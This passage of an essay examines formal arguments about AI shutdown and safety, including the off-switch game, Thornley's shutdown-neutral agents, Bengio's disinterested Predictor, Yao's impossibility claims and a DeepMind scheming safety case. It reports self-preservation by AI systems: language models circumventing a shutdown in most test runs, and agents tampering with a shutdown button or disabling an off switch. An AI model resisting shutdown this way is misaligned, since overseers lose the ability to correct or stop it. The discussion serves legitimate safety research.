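In the example they are 8 and 6. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out well or badly. A remedy needs a result like this, which shows that the changed agent has a reason to behave well.

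One objection is that the robot's reason to wait shrinks towards zero as it learns what people want, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in their own graphs. People also make mistakes, so the table extends the example to a human who always stops bad plans but also wrongly stops 5% of good ones.

| Chance of harm, as the robot sees it | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, perfect human | Value of waiting, human who makes mistakes |
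|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 5% | 8 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

Once the robot puts the chance of harm below about 1.6%, it does better by bypassing this human. Sometimes people would want that. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. Bypassing the human loses little if the robot has learned correctly, but it is dangerous if the robot is confident and wrong. If the robot estimates the chance of harm at 1% when it is really 20%, it will act at once and achieve 2 on average instead of 7.6.

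Designers could keep the robot permanently unsure, but that would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan only from how the human uses the switch. If it could investigate by itself, it might disable the switch, find out whether the plan was good and get the full 8, which is more than it gets by waiting for a human who makes mistakes. The paper acknowledges this possibility.

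A more basic limit is that the robot already has the right aim and lacks only knowledge. Developers would have to produce that aim through training, and the third link in the chain is the claim that training may produce a different aim.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or tamper with it to make someone more or less likely to press it. Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises Thornley's argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

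Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent does not interfere, and the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. If the agent values carrying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, not interfering is worth 7, lowering the chance is worth 9.4, and raising it is worth 4.6, so the agent tries to prevent the shutdown. If it valued shutting down at 12, it would try to cause the shutdown.

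Thornley proves this without assigning numbers to outcomes. He needs six assumptions, most of them standard, such as that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later. Under these assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen when the button stays unpressed, and reliably presses the button if it prefers what will happen when it is pressed.

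So Thornley proposes to remove the preference. His agents would have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. They would prefer two coins to one when the lengths were equal, but would have no preference between a shorter course of events and a longer one, however many coins each brought.

This can't mean that the agent is indifferent. If it were indifferent between one coin in a short run and one in a long run, and between that long run and *two* coins in a short run, it would also have to be indifferent between one coin and two in a short run, which would make it useless. It has to be more like someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law, and still can't after a small pay rise in either.

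#### The experiments and the price

Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. Agents received less reward for a run length they kept choosing, so they did best by varying the length at random.

The researchers scored the agents on two measures. *Neutrality* is −Σ p log₂ p, where *p* is the chance that the agent picks each run length. With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. *Usefulness* compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

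This is good evidence that training can produce the intended behaviour in a very simple world. Thorstad objects that the second measure, usefulness, doesn't reflect a large loss of coins. In one grid, an agent that delays its shutdown can collect both of the available coins. An ordinary agent always does this. A neutral agent does it half the time, so if a short run yields one coin, it averages 1.5 coins instead of 2. If the long run offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would average about 500 and still have a perfect usefulness score.

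A company would not want a delivery robot that recharged its battery only half the time, even though a defender can reply that the agent is supposed to ignore how its actions affect its own lifespan. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The proposal will be much more attractive if developers can limit neutrality to shutdowns that people order.

Thorstad would change a different assumption of Thornley's, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when he asks. Similarly, an agent that cared about people's wishes would dislike ignoring a request to shut down. It would also take the request as evidence that carrying on was dangerous, much like the robot in the off-switch game.

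Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad answers that they would need to train it separately only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after people told it to stop. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, which doesn't show that agents would be so callous. But it does little to reassure anyone who thinks training might produce such an agent.

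Tests on language models suggest that a simpler remedy may sometimes be enough. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5 but only to 72% in Grok 4, which needed a much stronger instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining *how* to comply. The behaviour in these models seems to have come at least partly from confusion about the instructions, so the results are weak evidence about an agent with a strong reason to avoid shutdown.

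#### Putting obedience above everything else

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes another assumption. The value an agent places on shutting down has to depend on what the person wants, because no fixed value works. If the agent's task is worth 50 and shutting down is always worth 100, it shuts down even when nobody asks. If shutting down is always worth 20, it carries on with the task even when somebody asks it to shut down.

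The paper also proposes ranking obedience above any amount of success at the task, so that task success matters only when choosing between equally obedient actions. This prevents the agent from giving up obedience for a large enough reward. But an agent that took the ranking literally would abandon its task if doing so reduced the chance of missing an instruction by even one in a trillion.

As these proposals show, each assumption of a theorem about shutdown suggests a possible change, and the proof makes clear what that change would have to achieve. The proof can't show which change developers could produce by training.

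### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Someone could avoid the shutdown problem by not building an agent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) attributes many of the dangers to training that rewards a system for the effects of its outputs, such as people's approval. It proposes a "Predictor" that never receives such a reward.

The Predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. Its target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from updating broad initial beliefs on a fixed dataset. Before training, software labels most text as a record that somebody said something. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the data record only that the Society made this claim. The Predictor has to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true.

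Training then moves the Predictor closer to the posterior, and never scores a prediction by what happened after someone used it. Before the system releases an answer, a *guardrail* uses the Predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer.

The paper also expresses the Predictor's lack of a stake as a symmetry. For example, a number might move up or down by one at each step, partly in response to published forecasts. If the starting beliefs treat up and down alike, the Predictor's forecasts for positive numbers must mirror those for negative ones. It therefore can't steer the number to 10 from every starting point, because any pull towards 10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. As Bengio and colleagues point out, it could still steer the number to zero,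 which is its own mirror image.

#### What the two arguments establish

The argument for accuracy is that a Predictor with enough data and computing power will rarely be confident when the posterior is not. Suppose the Predictor gives a statement a 97% chance and the posterior gives it 85%. If the Predictor converges to the posterior, gaps as large as this 12-point one become rare. The paper proves that convergence makes such gaps rare, but assumes that the Predictor converges.

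The argument for safety allows for a Predictor that is still imperfect. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into groups by how well they score in training. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit. Their theorem is:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when their settings are random. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is instead a billion, the bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The proof takes only a few lines. If the dangerous share is at most *C* × *R* in every group, it is also at most *C* × *R* overall.

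The proposal therefore depends on *C* and *R* being small, which the paper argues but does not prove. It argues that *R* is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could do severe psychological harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 people. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

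The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper gives this number only for a sense of scale. But it is misleading, because mistakes often have a common cause. If 1% of Predictors underrated slow psychological harm in general, they might make all 10,000 mistakes together, and *R* would be about 1% instead of almost zero.

The argument for a small *C* is that training never rewards a prediction for its consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, and is the design's main attraction. But like the argument that most possible motives are bad, it relies partly on counting possibilities, which is not enough without knowing which ones training selects.

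The paper makes several other assumptions:

- The Predictor understands statements as people intend them.
- The data contain enough information for the posterior to recognise the relevant dangers.
- Answers that are each acceptable don't add up to serious harm.
- The designers have specified the right harm.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that defining harm well enough to withstand optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself, but argue that their guardrail can work with an imperfect definition. They also propose testing the claim that *R* is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, though finding none would not prove it.

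The theorem doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents that developers build on top of one. Leaving out agents matters a lot, because companies mostly want AI that can do work. The design may be more useful for checking other systems than for replacing them.

### Proofs that alignment is impossible

A theorem that needed almost no assumptions would give designers very little to change. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) claims five groups of such results and concludes that machine learning cannot make highly capable AI safe. The best of them concerns checking whether a system is safe.

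The proof starts with a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. Yao imagines a system that takes values for these variables as its input and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is a *tautology*, meaning that it is true for every input. A fast method for checking the safety of any system would therefore also recognise tautologies quickly. That problem is *coNP-complete*, so a fast method for it would exist only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

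This argument is sound, but it covers only methods that have to work for *every* system flexible enough to represent any such formula. A developer needs to check only one system, and can choose a design that is easier to check. A program that refuses every request is trivial to verify, and engineers routinely verify parts of computer chips even though the general problem is just as hard.

Yao defends worst-case reasoning by arguing that a capable, misaligned AI would search for the rare situations in which safety measures fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but not to assume that developers will build the system that is hardest to check.

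The result also covers less than the paper claims. Yao says it applies to practical safety standards such as one failure in a billion, but the proof covers only error rates below 1/2^m. That limit is already less than one in a billion when *m* is 30, and it shrinks further as systems become more complex. For higher error rates, random testing works whatever the value of *m*. About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. The harder problem, which the theorem doesn't address, is that real situations may differ from the tests.

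#### Safe systems with zero volume

Yao also claims that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of possible settings, so training will almost never find one. The proof is wrong. Yao argues that any safe setting has an unsafe one arbitrarily close to it. But a system that is safe with some margin stays safe after a small enough change, just as a lorry one metre lower than a bridge still fits under it with an extra centimetre of cargo on top.

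In the paper's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met its safety threshold. If the safe policies had zero volume, almost certainly none would have met it. A related theorem, that training paths never reach the safe set, assumes as an axiom that the set is too thin to hit.

#### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Many claims about the difficulty of other problems relied on it. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and notes that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

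Yao doesn't use the hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect the coNP-completeness result. But the paper also says that the computation needed to check safety grows exponentially, which coNP-completeness alone doesn't imply. The hypothesis would have been the natural way to defend that claim. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation has no solution, so a faster algorithm for 3-SAT also recognises many tautologies faster.

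An algorithm that is faster than exponential may still be too slow in practice. One that took 2^√n steps would need 2^1,000 steps for a million variables. P versus NP also remains open, so checking every possible system may be infeasible. People who rely on impossibility results should still say exactly which assumption they need, because even a widely accepted one can turn out to be false.

### From a theorem to a deployed system

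A correct proof of safety is about a mathematical model, so somebody also has to show that the system a company releases resembles that model. Engineers do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A theorem could support one step of that argument. To use the off-switch theorem, for example, a company would need evidence that its system aims at what people want, that the system is suitably unsure what that is, and that its operators rarely press the off switch by mistake.

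Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. It concerned *scheming*, and the core of the argument was short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it can't cause severe harm in this way.

The safety case's conclusion follows from its premises, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that key terms had no clear definition. It is unclear how bad "severe harm" is, whether "internal deployment" means use by a few teams or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory. If the tests cover a model without tools and employees use it with them, the conclusion no longer follows.

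The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth. DeepMind supported it by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but its evidence was little more than an analogy with employees. Barrett and colleagues offer two counterexamples that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

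The Knight Capital example is weaker than it looks because the loss fell below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about sabotage. But if ordinary controls can let through an accidental change that does billions of dollars of damage, they could also let through a deliberate one that looks accidental. The premise therefore needs much better support.

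A safety case for the disinterested Predictor would currently have a gap in a similar place. Its theorem is correct, but a company would have to supply values for *C* and *R*, and Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute either directly.

### When AI writes the proofs

As Fortnow also reports, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI can now produce such proofs for very hard problems, so formal work on alignment should take much less effort. A researcher could take the off-switch theorem and ask what happens with several robots, a forgetful human or a robot that can investigate on its own. AI could prove or refute each version, and search for the weakest assumptions under which the robot still waits. Researchers can now try many more changes to the assumptions, which may be a good way to find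 remedies.

Machine checking would also catch some bad arguments. Yao reported in 2025 that a Lean check of the paper's main theorems was under way. The check would reject the proof that safe systems have zero volume. But it would accept the theorem about training paths, which follows from the axiom that the safe set is too thin, because Lean does not check whether axioms are true of any real system.

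Choosing definitions may be the hardest part. Mathematicians agreed on what 3-SAT was long before anyone found a faster algorithm for it, but alignment researchers don't agree on what the shutdown problem is. Thorstad quotes a 2015 version by Nate Soares and colleagues, in which an agent must let people alter or switch it off, avoid deceiving them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it. Thornley requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, never try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise do its job well. Thorstad's own version applies only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and it allows the agent to encourage people to switch it off. An agent that did so could meet Thorstad's definition and fail Thornley's, so a proof about one might be useless for the other.

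AI may help less with definitions than with proofs. Deciding whether a definition of "harm" captures what people care about takes judgement, and models' judgement has improved less than their work on tasks that a computer can check.

Proofs that take little effort to produce could also make it easier to mislead people. Someone who wants to show that a product is safe, or that safety is impossible, can have AI search for assumptions that lead to that conclusion and then present a computer-certified proof. Referees will be able to spend less time checking algebra but will need to examine the definitions and assumptions more closely.
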